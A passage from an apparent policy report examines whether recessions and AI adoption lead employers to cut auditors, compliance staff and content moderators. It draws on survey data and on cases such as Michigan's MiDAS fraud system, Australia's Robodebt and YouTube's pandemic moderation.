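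Their model also shows why timing might matter so much. A sudden improvement in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. When the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of 1% and recover after about seven years. Firms need time to expand production and create work for the people whom AI has freed, and when adoption is slow, expansion nearly keeps up. A recession that squeezed years of adoption into one or two would resemble the sudden case, and weak demand would give firms even less reason to expand.

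Some evidence from the computer era supports the idea that job losses come before gains. Esposito and Zhang measured American industries' exposure to automation patents and tracked their employment from 1978. By 1982, in an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, employment at older firms had fallen by about 5% of the industry's initial employment, relative to an industry with average exposure. Newer firms had offset less than one percentage point of that, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. But 1982 was also the last year of a deep recession, which may have caused some of the early losses.

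These studies compare workers and industries by their exposure to AI, but the claim about recessions concerns employers that are short of money. A better test would compare organisations that do similar work, only some of which have lost revenue, and record which of them hand more work to AI. US non-profits could provide such a test. They have announced 22,487 job cuts in 2026, almost four times as many as in the whole of 2024, and Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, says they have little to cut besides staff when funding tightens. The layoff count doesn't show whether AI now does any of the work those people did.

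## Whether oversight jobs are cut in hard times

Past downturns eliminated some oversight jobs and created others. In 2009 about one in five North American internal audit departments lost staff, but over the next few years large banks hired tens of thousands of compliance staff. Whether an employer cuts oversight jobs depends largely on who pays for the work and who would bear the financial losses from mistakes.

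### Why reviewers are easy to cut

Sales soon fall when a salesperson leaves, but when a claims reviewer leaves, the insurer saves a salary and nobody sees the mistakes the reviewer would have caught. The insurer may not even gain from catching them. Suppose a reviewer who costs $80,000 a year finds 100 mistakes, half of which would have overpaid a customer by $1,500 and half of which would have underpaid one by the same amount. Correcting these $150,000 of mistakes saves the insurer $75,000 in overpayments but adds $75,000 in payments to underpaid customers, so the insurer gains nothing to offset the reviewer's salary.

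The reviewer may also prevent lawsuits. If one in ten of the 50 underpaid customers would have sued, at a cost to the insurer of $40,000 each, the reviewer saves another $200,000 and is well worth keeping. But the insurer must pay the salary every month, while the lawsuits would arrive years from now, so a firm that may not survive the year will care more about the salary.

Tax auditing shows how late the damage from staff cuts can appear. In fiscal year 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost about 27% of the staff who examine returns and collect unpaid tax, and it began 30% fewer audits of individuals. Yet taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Collection work also brought in 17% more than in 2023, largely because the IRS had resumed sending automated notices that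 it had paused during the pandemic. Someone looking only at total revenue might have concluded that the IRS could manage without the auditors.

Much review work is also routine enough to automate, since it consists of comparing a document with a rule. In its shareholder letter for 2015, JPMorgan Chase reported that software screened $105 trillion of payments a month for signs of money laundering. People reviewed only the 55,000 or so transactions the software flagged.

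### What can protect them

A company can obey a law that requires a check and still assign fewer people to it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed US companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. PwC's *State of the Internal Audit Profession* (2009) described internal audit departments as "accustomed to nearly untouchable status" in the years after the act, but PwC expected the recession to flatten or shrink their budgets and leave long-vacant posts empty.

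Liability gives employers a reason to keep reviewers, because the employer pays for missed errors. In *The compliance function at an inflection point*, Bevan, Kaminski and colleagues (2019) put the fines and losses from compliance failures at financial institutions at more than $300bn in the years after the 2008 crisis. The federal penalty for errors in food aid gives Michigan a similar reason to pay for checks, but it does not give the state a reason to look for families it wrongly turned away.

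A crisis can also increase demand for supervision if the public and lawmakers blame it on weak oversight. They blamed banks for the 2008 crisis, but nobody blamed auditors for the 2020 recession.

### Internal auditors in two recessions

Internal auditors check the accounts, controls and procedures of the organisation they work for. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), has surveyed North American audit departments about staff and budgets since 2008. The IIA's *2021 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2021) compares the answers.

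| Year | Departments that cut staff | Departments that added staff | Departments whose budget fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8% | 22% | 14% |
| 2009 | 19% | 20% | 29% |
| 2010 | 17% | 17% | 28% |
| 2011–2019 (average) | 11% | 25% | 15% |
| 2020 | 18% | 18% | 36% |

Staff cuts at audit departments became about twice as common in both recessions, but even in 2009 slightly more departments grew than shrank. The net loss of staff in 2020 was small, at little more than 1% if all departments were the same size. Departments that made cuts lost an average of 27% of their staff, while an equal number of departments grew by an average of 20%. The survey probably understates the losses somewhat, because companies that abolished their audit departments had no audit staff to respond.

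Among departments that shrank in 2020, those with fewer than ten people lost 39% of their staff on average, while larger ones lost 14%. In 2009, the departments affected by cuts lost an average of 21% of their staff, according to a separate IIA poll reported in Accounting Today's *Internal Audit Staff Hit Hard by Recession*. Cuts were more common at Fortune 500 companies but averaged only 12%.

Audit managers mostly saved money elsewhere before they cut staff. In 2020, 83% of audit departments reduced travel, which the pandemic had made difficult anyway, and 26% spent less on outside contractors. Only 17% reduced their staff budget. Departments also planned to spend more of their time on financial reporting, where listed companies have legal duties, while the share for checking day-to-day operations continued a five-year decline. This suggests legal duties protect particular checks better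 than they protect the department as a whole.

There is little sign that software replaced the auditors who left. Of the departments that shrank in 2020, 47% gave budget cuts as the main reason and only 5% gave greater efficiency. The share of departments cutting staff then fell to 12% in 2021, according to a later IIA release, and to 9% in the survey that TMCnet (2024) reported.

In 2025, the share of audit departments cutting staff returned to 18% without a recession. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* notes that AI was spreading in workplaces that year, but the survey does not establish that AI caused the cuts. Financial firms were again the least affected, with 10% cutting audit staff, compared with 28% of other privately held companies. The gap was the same in 2020. Supervision by financial regulators may explain the gap, though financial firms also came through the pandemic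 better than most.

### Why banks hired after 2008

JPMorgan Chase employed 24,000 people in control work in 2011 and 43,000 by the end of 2015. The bank counts risk, finance, legal and audit work as control work, as well as compliance (making sure the bank follows the law). Its annual spending on controls rose from $6bn to about $9bn. The bank's total workforce stayed at about 181,000, so control staff grew from 13% of employees to 24%, according to calculations by PCBB (2016), a service company for community banks.

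Other banks also added compliance staff. Citibank expected to have 30,000 by the end of 2014, a third more than in 2011, according to NYC Biz News. BNP Paribas's compliance staff grew from 1,732 in 2014 to 3,770 in 2017. Financial Planning's *U.S. Bank posts big jump in compliance, regulatory staff* reports that the number at U.S. Bank doubled in three years to about 10% of employees.

This hiring by banks is the best evidence against the claim that employers cut oversight when times are hard, but most of it took place in the recovery. Banks were responding to new rules, including the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and to very large fines. A recession that began with falling AI shares or higher interest rates might not lead to new rules or fines like these.

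The hiring did not last either. eFinancialCareers' *How compliance jobs in investment banks fell down to earth* (2019) describes banks trying to limit their compliance spending. JPMorgan Chase had already told shareholders that it had set up many of the new checks in a hurry, and that automating work then done by hand would lower costs. When a bank hires thousands of people to collect and compare documents, it is hiring them for work that AI can now do. These jobs might therefore be less secure in the next recession than their history suggests.

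### Trust-and-safety teams in 2022 and 2023

Trust-and-safety staff write and enforce an online platform's rules on harmful content. Many lost their jobs when technology companies laid off tens of thousands of workers in late 2022 and early 2023. The layoffs came during a slump in the technology industry, not a US recession.

The most detailed figures are for Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to demand them, and its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) reports the company's answers.

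| Twitter staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter kept most of the people who looked at individual posts and lost most of the engineers who worked on its safety systems. In the terms used for Michigan's benefits office, it kept reviewers and cut the people best placed to notice a whole system failing. A count of moderators alone would not have shown the loss of engineers. Lack of money was only one possible motive, because Twitter also had a new owner with strong views about moderation.

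Cuts at other companies are harder to measure. ABC17 News reports in *‘It’s an especially bad time’* that Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming platform, laid off some responsible AI staff, and that Microsoft cut a team focused on ethical AI products. According to PYMNTS, Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, shrank by at least a third, and job adverts with "trust and safety" in the title fell by 70% in a year. Meta told KQED that it still had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security, but declined to say how many it had laid off.

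These companies were dismissing people in many departments, and without comparable figures for the rest of their staff, nobody can tell whether safety teams fared worse than average. There is no yearly series like the IIA's for auditors that covers content moderators or insurance claims reviewers, so the evidence for both groups is limited to a handful of episodes.

### States and cities after the Great Recession

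Nearly every US state has to balance its operating budget, so when tax revenue falls it must raise taxes, draw on reserves or spend less. The cuts come late. State and local governments added 142,000 jobs during the Great Recession, according to EPI's *State and local governments still desperately need federal fiscal aid*. They lost 215,000 in the first year of the recovery, while federal aid was still limiting the losses, and 368,000 in the second. Their employment reached its lowest point in July 2013, four years after the recession ended.

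State governments had 1.3% fewer jobs in December 2012 than five years earlier, local governments had 2.9% fewer, and private employers had 3.0% fewer (Rockefeller Institute, 2013). Governments had cut no more deeply than firms, but they recovered more slowly. Allegretto, Brown and Curchin (2023), in *Trends in State and Local Government Employment*, found that some of these government jobs had not returned when the 2020 recession began. *State and Local Government Job Growth Lags as Economy Recovers* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2021) reports that governments usually cut jobs later than businesses do, but in the 2020 recession they cut them almost as soon.

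If the next recession follows the pattern of 2008, a benefits agency would get extra applicants for a year or two before its deepest staff cuts, which may be enough time to install an AI system. The agency might use the system first to cope with the queue, and later to replace staff when its budget fell.

These totals don't separate reviewers from teachers, police officers and other public employees. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that administrative employees had some of the larger cuts, while parks and recreation departments, which rely more on user fees, fared better. This is only a hint about reviewers, because administrative employees include receptionists as well as auditors. No national data series tracks state inspectors or eligibility reviewers across several recessions.

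### Federal inspectors and tax auditors

The federal government can borrow in a recession, so it has less need to cut staff. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, averaged about 38,500 inspections a year under George W. Bush and 38,100 under Barack Obama, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2026). The Great Recession began under Bush and ended under Obama. Eight-year averages could hide a brief dip, but inspections fell further under Donald Trump's first administration, to about 32,600 a year. In April 2019, during a long expansion, OSHA had about 870 inspectors, then the fewest in its history.

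Enforcement staff at the IRS declined for longer, shrinking by roughly 30% between 2010 and 2021 as Congress cut the agency's budget, according to a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee that blames Republicans for the cuts. The decline began after the recession and continued through years of economic growth. The recession may have helped create pressure for smaller budgets, but politics kept them small afterward.

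Banking regulators would make a useful comparison because fees from banks pay for much of their work, so a tax shortfall should hardly affect them. But several agencies employ bank examiners, and no single data series appears to cover examiners at all of these agencies over the business cycle.

### The federal cuts of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce for political reasons, when there was no recession. The cuts show what happens to oversight staff when an employer cuts quickly, but not whether recessions lead to cuts in oversight.

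The IRS lost 31,273 employees in a year, about 30% of its workforce, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) by TIGTA, the agency's inspector general. The losses included 33% of revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, and 32% of tax examiners, who check returns as they come in. Examination and collection staff together fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. Part of that drop reversed a recent hiring drive, but the January 2026 figure was still 13% lower than in 2023.

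Most of those who left had accepted an offer to resign with months of pay, so the agency had limited control over which skills it lost. It later invited 1,262 of them back, and 422 returned. When it hired again, it added 2,238 people to answer taxpayers' telephone calls and only 49 tax examiners. Taxpayers complain immediately when they cannot get through by phone, but not when an audit never takes place.

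OSHA lost 110 inspectors between February 2024 and June 2025, which left it with 736, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The Trump administration was not the only cause, since a hiring freeze had been in place since January 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*.

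Fee funding helped some reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In February 2025 the agency dismissed staff who assess medical devices, including specialists in AI and digital health, and called many of them back within days. Device makers' fees partly funded many of these posts, and the industry objected to the dismissals, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. An FDA employee told RAPS that most of those returning seemed to be paid from fees. Those returning included 12 people who approve AI software for medical use, according to SC Media. The fees did not prevent the dismissals, but they gave device makers an argument for reversing them. Device makers also need reviewers to sell their products, while few taxpayers would say they need tax auditors.

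The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then home to the government's AI Safety Institute, at first lost fewer people than many had feared. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 recent recruits in March 2025, none of them technical staff. But by early 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 jobs, including 89 at a laboratory that tests the government's encryption, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). It is unclear how many of those jobs involved AI safety.

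### Whether AI filled the gaps at the IRS

FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for the IRS's losses. The number of AI uses the agency listed rose from 107 at the end of 2024 to 126 in June 2025. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some entries were old projects that the IRS had been slow to list.

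The cuts also removed people who made the AI work. A technology team that had supported 11 AI projects lost half its staff and paused or suspended its support for 10 of them. The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors.

The software also could not replace auditors directly. Most of the IRS's tools for finding tax evasion rank returns by risk, and an official then decides whether to investigate. One official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for choosing returns to audit, because it might have nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits also produce fewer results for training the next model. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that the IRS accounted for nearly half of the AI uses in a later Treasury list, but that a search for "collections" or "enforcement" found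 nothing.

The IRS therefore cut oversight staff abruptly without an AI system ready to replace them. A private insurer with a finished claims system might manage the change better. But an organisation that dismisses its technical staff along with its reviewers will find it hard to automate the reviewers' work.

### Which oversight jobs are most exposed

An oversight job is least likely to be cut when the law requires the check, a fee funds it, and the people who pay the fee want the work done. It is most likely to be cut when the check is optional and competes for general revenue with services whose failure people notice immediately.

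It is less clear whether contractors are more likely to be cut than employees. Contractors are easier to dismiss, and in 2020 more audit departments cut outside help than cut their own staff. But Twitter cut a much smaller share of its contract moderators than of its employed ones, perhaps because contractors cost less and did the daily work that kept the platform usable.

| Oversight job | Does the law require the check? | Source of money | Usual employment | Likely exposure in a recession |
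|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reviewer | Yes | Industry fees and taxes | Direct | Low |
| Bank compliance officer | Mostly | Bank's own revenue | Direct | Low after a banking crisis, otherwise moderate |
| Internal auditor, listed company | For financial reporting | Company's own revenue | Direct, with some contractors | Moderate |
| Internal auditor, private company | Often not | Company's own revenue | Direct, with some contractors | High, especially in small teams |
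| State benefits reviewer | Partly | State and federal taxes | Direct | High, but with a delay of a year or more |
| Federal tax auditor | Yes, but with no fixed number of audits | Mainly federal taxes | Direct | Depends more on politics than on recessions |
| Content moderator | Varies by country | Mostly advertising | Mostly contractors | High for optional work |

The ratings are judgements, and only those for internal auditors rest on yearly figures from more than one recession. They also assume that AI remains a tool for reviewers. If a regulator accepted an AI system's check as meeting the legal requirement, a bank could obey the law with far fewer compliance officers, and the law would do little to protect their jobs.

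## Cases in which human reviewers were replaced abruptly

Organisations that abruptly replaced human reviewers with software have usually made more mistakes afterwards. YouTube started bringing reviewers back after about six months. Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide fraud cases alone for almost two years, and the Australian government pursued unlawful debts for more than four years. Only Michigan's change stemmed from a recession, but the agency cut staff during the recovery.

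### YouTube in the pandemic

In March 2020 YouTube began sending many of its video reviewers home to protect them from Covid-19. Until then, software flagged videos that might break the rules, and people decided whether they did. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, and their decisions helped train the software.

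With fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to let software remove videos without human review. This meant taking down more harmless videos, but removing only what the remaining staff had time to check would have left more harmful ones online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

Total removals nearly doubled, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. MyJoyOnline reported that appeals also roughly doubled, from 165,941 to 325,439. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the others.

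| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1m | 11.4m |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 163,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube therefore reinstated about four times as many videos as before. It almost certainly removed more videos by mistake than it reinstated, because people appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. Mistakes probably made up less than half of all removals, though, since people who have clearly broken the rules have less reason to appeal. The true error rate was probably between 1.4% and 50%, and the published figures cannot narrow that range much.

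YouTube limited the damage. It normally penalises a channel with a "strike" when it removes a video, but it issued none for videos that only software had checked, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. In effect, YouTube moved part of its human review from before a removal to after it. This required far fewer reviewers, because there were about 325,000 appeals to check instead of many millions of flagged videos, but creators whose harmless videos were removed had to notice the removal and appeal.

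YouTube had expected these errors and had warned creators about them in March. By September it was bringing more moderators back. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, announced this in an interview with the Financial Times. The newspaper's report, quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), called the machines "overzealous censors". YouTube could bring its reviewers back quickly because it had sent them home instead of dismissing them.

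### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook, which also owns Instagram, sent its reviewers home in the same month and for the same reason. It had depended on them most for posts about suicide, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) explains that people reviewed this material and helped improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies of it.

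Enforcement fell in those areas and rose in others. The third-quarter figures come from Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

| Posts that the company acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6m | 22.5m | 22.1m |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8m | 3.2m | 6.5m |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | About 1m | 0.5m | 1.0m |

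Facebook acted against 5 million posts about suicide and self-harm in the last quarter of 2019, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. That number fell to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. The reviewers left only in March, so their absence can explain little of the first, larger drop. The counts evidently also change for other reasons, such as changes in what people post or in the software. On Instagram, the number rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third.

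Automation came closest to working acceptably on hate speech. Of the hate speech Facebook acted on in the second quarter, its software found 95% before any user reported it, up from 89%. Facebook had expanded the software in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved it in English during the first quarter, so much of the work was under way before the reviewers left. By the third quarter, users saw hate speech in about 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, but Facebook had never published that figure before, so it does not show whether users were seeing more or less than they had with a full review staff. A larger number of removals also does not show that the removals were correct.

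Appeals would normally help to answer that question, but Facebook could not always offer them. EFF, a digital-rights group, found that the company recorded no appeals on Instagram in the second quarter. In the first quarter, Instagram had removed about a million images as child nudity or exploitation and restored 16,200 after users appealed. In the second, it removed about half a million and restored ten. At the earlier rate, it would have restored roughly 8,000. Instagram probably left thousands of wrongly removed images down, because any improvement in the software's accuracy could hardly explain so large a difference.

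A company can find some of its mistakes without user appeals. Facebook removed 8.7 million posts as terrorist content in the second quarter and later restored 533,000 of them without an appeal. That was about 6% of the removals, up from about 3% in the first quarter. The share of reversed removals also roughly doubled at YouTube.

The shortage of reviewers also kept Facebook from estimating how often users saw nudity or graphic violence in the second quarter, because the company gave priority to removing harmful posts. By August, many reviewers were working from home and a smaller number were back in its offices. In November, Facebook still had fewer reviewers than normal and reserved them for the most sensitive material.

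### Michigan's unemployment agency

During the Great Recession, a surge of claims overwhelmed the agency that pays unemployment benefits in Michigan. *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (Michigan Public, 2011) reports that state auditors found the agency had missed overpayments and fraud during the surge, at an estimated cost of $260m. By 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8bn, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency had also failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. It hired consultants in 2010, and in August 2011 the state signed a contract for new software, which became the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

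The agency hired more than 175 temporary workers in early 2009, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012), and did not cut staff during the recession. In 2012 it laid off about 400 people, 225 of them permanent employees, because unemployment had fallen and the agency's federal funding had fallen with it. The agency lost a third of its workforce, according to Bridge Michigan. Managers had bought the software partly to make the agency more efficient, so they may have expected to need fewer people anyway. Service was poor before the software arrived. In August 2012, staff answered fewer than 10% of more than a million calls, according to Michigan Public (2012).

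The agency's staff used to judge whether someone who was overpaid had committed fraud or made a mistake. The consulting firm CSG found that staff were reluctant to call overpayments fraud because they thought the punishment too harsh, and it advised the agency to change that attitude. CSG also advised that the software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the software decide. Michigan's food-aid department now uses its AI case reader roughly as CSG recommended.

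U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* sets out how a fully automated case proceeded:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what the claimant had reported. If they did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. MiDAS recorded a late or missing answer as deliberate fraud.
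3. If the claimant did answer, certain multiple-choice responses also led to a finding of fraud, even from someone who said the mistake was unintentional.
4. MiDAS demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

Fraud requires intent, but the program had no way to establish a claimant's intent. One claimant never answered questionnaires that the agency had mailed to her old address. MiDAS found fraud in three cases against her, and records show that the decisions went through their final stages within seconds, late in the evening. The agency billed her for $9,355 in overpayments and $22,702 in penalties, and took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She acknowledged misreporting her wages but said it was an accident. In 2017 she nevertheless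 signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, and the total comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

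| How the agency had originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, according to Associated Press (2017). MIRS News Service attributes that figure to the agency's own review, though some accounts credit it to the state's Auditor General. In most of the overturned cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

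Involving a person does not ensure correct decisions. Investigators did much better than the software alone, but 44% of their findings were still wrong (second row). One likely reason is that staff who made fraud decisions used the same decision rules as the software. The comparison between investigators and software is rough, though, because the agency may have sent investigators different kinds of cases. Records described by Government Technology also point to a fault in importing data, which often left the system without the information it needed.

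Appeals revealed the problem slowly. The backlog of appeals exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), and agency officials should have known about the data fault more than a year before the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In February 2016 the Auditor General reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings that came before them. Most of those accused never reached a judge. Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of all the cases the agency counted for the period.

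Claimants who did not appeal still had substantial formal protections. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a federal appeals court noted that Michigan law gave claimants several levels of review, and that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notice before the agency took any money. It ruled that two supervisors were immune from the claims because clearly established law did not show that these procedures were inadequate. The ruling concerned what officials could have known, so it does not show that the fraud findings were correct.

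The agency also gained financially from the findings. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1m to $102.5m in four years. It refunded $20.8m after the review, and in January 2024 a judge approved a further $20m settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared the settlement. The refunds and settlement together came to less than half of the fund's growth, although some of the penalties were justified.

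After the switch-off, people again took part in every fraud decision, and the legislature later banned findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified. In its account of the settlement, Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state admitted nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government introduced an automated debt-recovery scheme, which the press called Robodebt, to save money when there was no recession. It was the main part of a May 2015 budget package that ministers expected to save A$1.7bn over five years, mostly by recovering overpaid benefits. Officials had previously looked into differences between what people told the benefits office and what they told the tax office. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the differences themselves, and the department recorded a debt if the explanation was missing or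 insufficient.

The department calculated the debts by income averaging. It took a person's earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the period in which the person had worked or claimed, although the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half while correctly reporting no income. Averaging over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits and to owe money.

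The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763bn from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751m from 381,000 of them, partly by deducting money from later benefits and tax refunds. The judge, Jonathan Beach, called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The court also heard of many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

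Officials had reason to know about the problem from the start. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had questioned averaging in late 2014. A policy adviser there warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law might have to change. But the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

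After the launch, further warnings came from the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, which repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it. Robodebt is an unusual case of lost oversight because a working appeals body identified the fault and had no effect on the scheme as a whole. Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept issuing new debts to other people.

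The government ended the scheme in November 2019, the same month claimants filed a class action. Bringing back human reviewers would not have made the scheme lawful, because a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis even if a person approved it. A first settlement, in 2021, paid about A$112m. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, which allowed them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement with another A$475m in compensation. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. Many can either choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment, which could take until mid-2028.

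### Meta and TikTok since 2025

Meta, the parent company of Facebook, turned to automation again in 2025, this time without an emergency. In May, NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Staff had used these reviews to check, before a new feature went live, whether it might invade users' privacy or harm children. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said that people would still examine new and complicated risks.

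In August 2025, TikTok told several hundred moderators in Britain that their jobs were at risk as it moved work to AI, other offices and contractors. It said automated systems already removed more than 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules.

Neither company was responding to a recession, and both meant their changes to last, unlike those of 2020. The effect of Meta's plan would be harder to observe. YouTube can roughly count its mistakes because creators can appeal when their videos are removed, but nobody receives a notice when a reviewer misses a privacy risk in a new product.

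### How much the cases say about recessions

The four earlier cases had different causes, and they lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Case | What forced the change | Connection with a recession | Checks that remained | Time until people returned or the scheme ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Covid-19 | Coincided with one | Appeals, with extra staff | About 6 months |
| Facebook and Instagram | Covid-19 | Coincided with one | Few appeals on Facebook and none on Instagram | Partial return within 5 months |
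| Michigan | Missed fraud, debt and pressure to cut costs | A recession caused the strain, but the layoffs came in the recovery | Appeals, and investigators in some cases | 22 months |
| Robodebt | A savings target | None | Appeals to a tribunal | 52 months |

The moderation cases provide almost no evidence about whether recessions lead employers to replace reviewers, since the companies feared infection, not falling revenue. They are more useful as evidence of what happens after reviewers are replaced. Several thousand reviewers stopped work within weeks while posts kept arriving, which is about as close to an experiment as a real organisation is likely to provide. In a recession, however, the reviewers would have lost their jobs, and an employer could not simply recall them when the errors became obvious.

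The recession had an indirect effect in Michigan. It brought so many claims that the agency missed fraud, which gave the state a reason to buy the software. It also brought temporary staff and federal money, both of which disappeared when unemployment fell. The software went live in October 2013, more than four years after the recession ended.

The loss of funding did not force Michigan to let a computer decide who had committed fraud. Other states faced similar cuts and responded differently. CNNMoney reported that about half of them were losing federal funds for unemployment staff in 2012. California moved workers to disability insurance and tax processing, and Rhode Island laid off 65 people.

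Haste does not explain the worst cases well. YouTube and Facebook had the least time to prepare, and their human reviewers were back at work within months. Michigan started its system more than two years after signing the software contract, and its consultants had recommended human review. Robodebt moved quickly, with a minister's approval in February 2015 and the first debts that July. But the legal warning was already on file, so more time would have helped only if officials had been willing to act on it.

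Poor design explains more of the errors than the removal of human reviewers does. Michigan's system and Robodebt both treated missing information as evidence against the claimant. Michigan's consultants had recommended spreading earnings over time when neither employer nor claimant supplied better figures, much as Robodebt did. People chose these rules, and a clerk who followed them faithfully would have made many of the same mistakes, although a clerk would have worked more slowly and might have complained.

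The organisation's own stake in avoiding mistakes probably mattered too. YouTube earns money from videos and needs the people who make them, so wrongful removals hurt its business. Michigan's agency collected penalties from people it had wrongly accused, and Robodebt's budget depended on finding debts. Neither had much financial reason to look for errors, and the people harmed were often too poor to fight. A recession would make such neglect more likely, because an organisation short of money has more reason to welcome a system that brings some in.

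The implications of these cases for current AI are less clear. The district court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt relied on simple division. A modern language model could identify an honest mistake from a claimant's explanation. But it would not help someone who never received the questionnaire, and it could not have made Robodebt's calculation lawful.

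The cases are also a biased sample. MiDAS and Robodebt are well documented because they went badly enough to lead to audits, lawsuits and, in Australia, a Royal Commission. An agency that replaced its reviewers and made no more mistakes than before would have attracted little attention, so these cases cannot show how often abrupt replacement fails.

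## How fewer reviewers weaken an institution's ability to catch errors

An organisation that cuts reviewers while making more decisions will miss more errors, unless software can send most of the wrong decisions to the remaining reviewers and those reviewers stay attentive and skilled. Research on banks and workplaces suggests that people also take more risks when fewer supervisors are watching. Lost reviewers can be replaced, but one regulator that lost most of its supervisors in 1983 needed more than two years and a great deal of outside help to do so.

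### The arithmetic of a smaller team

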